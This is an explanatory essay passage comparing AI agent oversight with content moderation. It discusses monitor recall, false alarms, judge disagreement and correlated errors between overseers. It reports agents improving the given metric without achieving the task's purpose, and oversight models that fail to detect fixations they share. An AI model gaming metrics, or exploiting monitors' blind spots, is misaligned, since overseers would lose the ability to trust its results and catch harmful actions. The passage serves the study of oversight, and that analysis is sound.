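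A company could reduce the number of flags people have to check by first sending them to a second, more careful monitor. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful actions that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. People would then have about 19 flags to check, nine of them correct. This assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to wrongly flag these innocent actions than any others. If both monitors are versions of the same model, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms, leaving people with about 500 flags to check.

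Missed actions may matter more than false alarms. At 95% recall, and assuming misses are independent, the first monitor alone has a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten. A platform that misses one hateful post in ten still removes most of them, but a single action by an agent could delete a company's records. However, a harmful plan often takes several steps, and each step gives the monitor another chance to detect it.

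### Why moderation is a useful comparison

AI oversight also resembles content moderation in that people and models disagree about the labels. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), AI judges read other models' answers and decided whether each one refused the request, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. This is a simpler question than whether a post is hateful. The researchers predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77%. A developer could therefore change a model's measured safety by changing the judge.

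Oversight also relies on proxy measures. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds significant technical and social shortcomings. It recommends better ways to link benchmark measurements to real-world outcomes. At Arcadia Impact, agents often improved the metric they were given without achieving the purpose of the task.

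AI companies mostly report on themselves. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that the company had changed this to 2% later that afternoon, along with four other metrics. The rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of performance, which may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check which numbers were right.

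The case for the comparison is that content moderators have already dealt with these difficulties for a decade. Facebook's 97% proactive rate impressed people who didn't know its recall, the share of all violating content that it caught. An AI company could make the same mistake, or encourage it, by announcing that its monitor had caught 97% of known incidents, when most of those incidents were known because the monitor had caught them.

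### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer can retrain an agent that behaves badly, which Facebook can't do with its users. The developer can also test the agent in thousands of situations before release and inspect its internal workings for signs of trouble. It can plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor catches, which makes recall much easier to measure than it was for hate speech, provided the planted actions resemble real ones. If the results are bad, the developer can keep the agent away from sensitive systems or not release it.

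Rules for AI agents can also be clearer than rules for content moderation. People argue about whether a joke is hateful, but a company can forbid an agent to delete files outside one folder and enforce that with ordinary software. False alarms also do less harm, because pausing an agent for five minutes doesn't silence anybody. Given all these advantages, moderation's disappointing results aren't enough reason to expect AI oversight to fail.

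However, an AI overseer may have the same faults as the system it oversees, a weakness that moderation mostly lacked. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe what they find. The researchers gave small models an unwanted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines, then built oracles from them. Each oracle was consistently poor at detecting the fixation it had, but could detect the other one.

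Shared faults are especially dangerous when people combine evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. The chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together. Bowkis and colleagues write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors in automated research will be correlated because the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training methods and data. A safety case that treats the results as independent could be wrong even if each piece of evidence is sound. Human researchers share biases too, so replacing the agents with people wouldn't remove the problem entirely.

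Using overseers from different developers should help, since each oracle missed only its own fixation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 77% of the time. Their disagreement makes either model's labels less trustworthy, but it also means that they don't make all the same mistakes, and a person could start by reading the answers they disagree about. To find mistakes that both models make, developers would still need people to check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.
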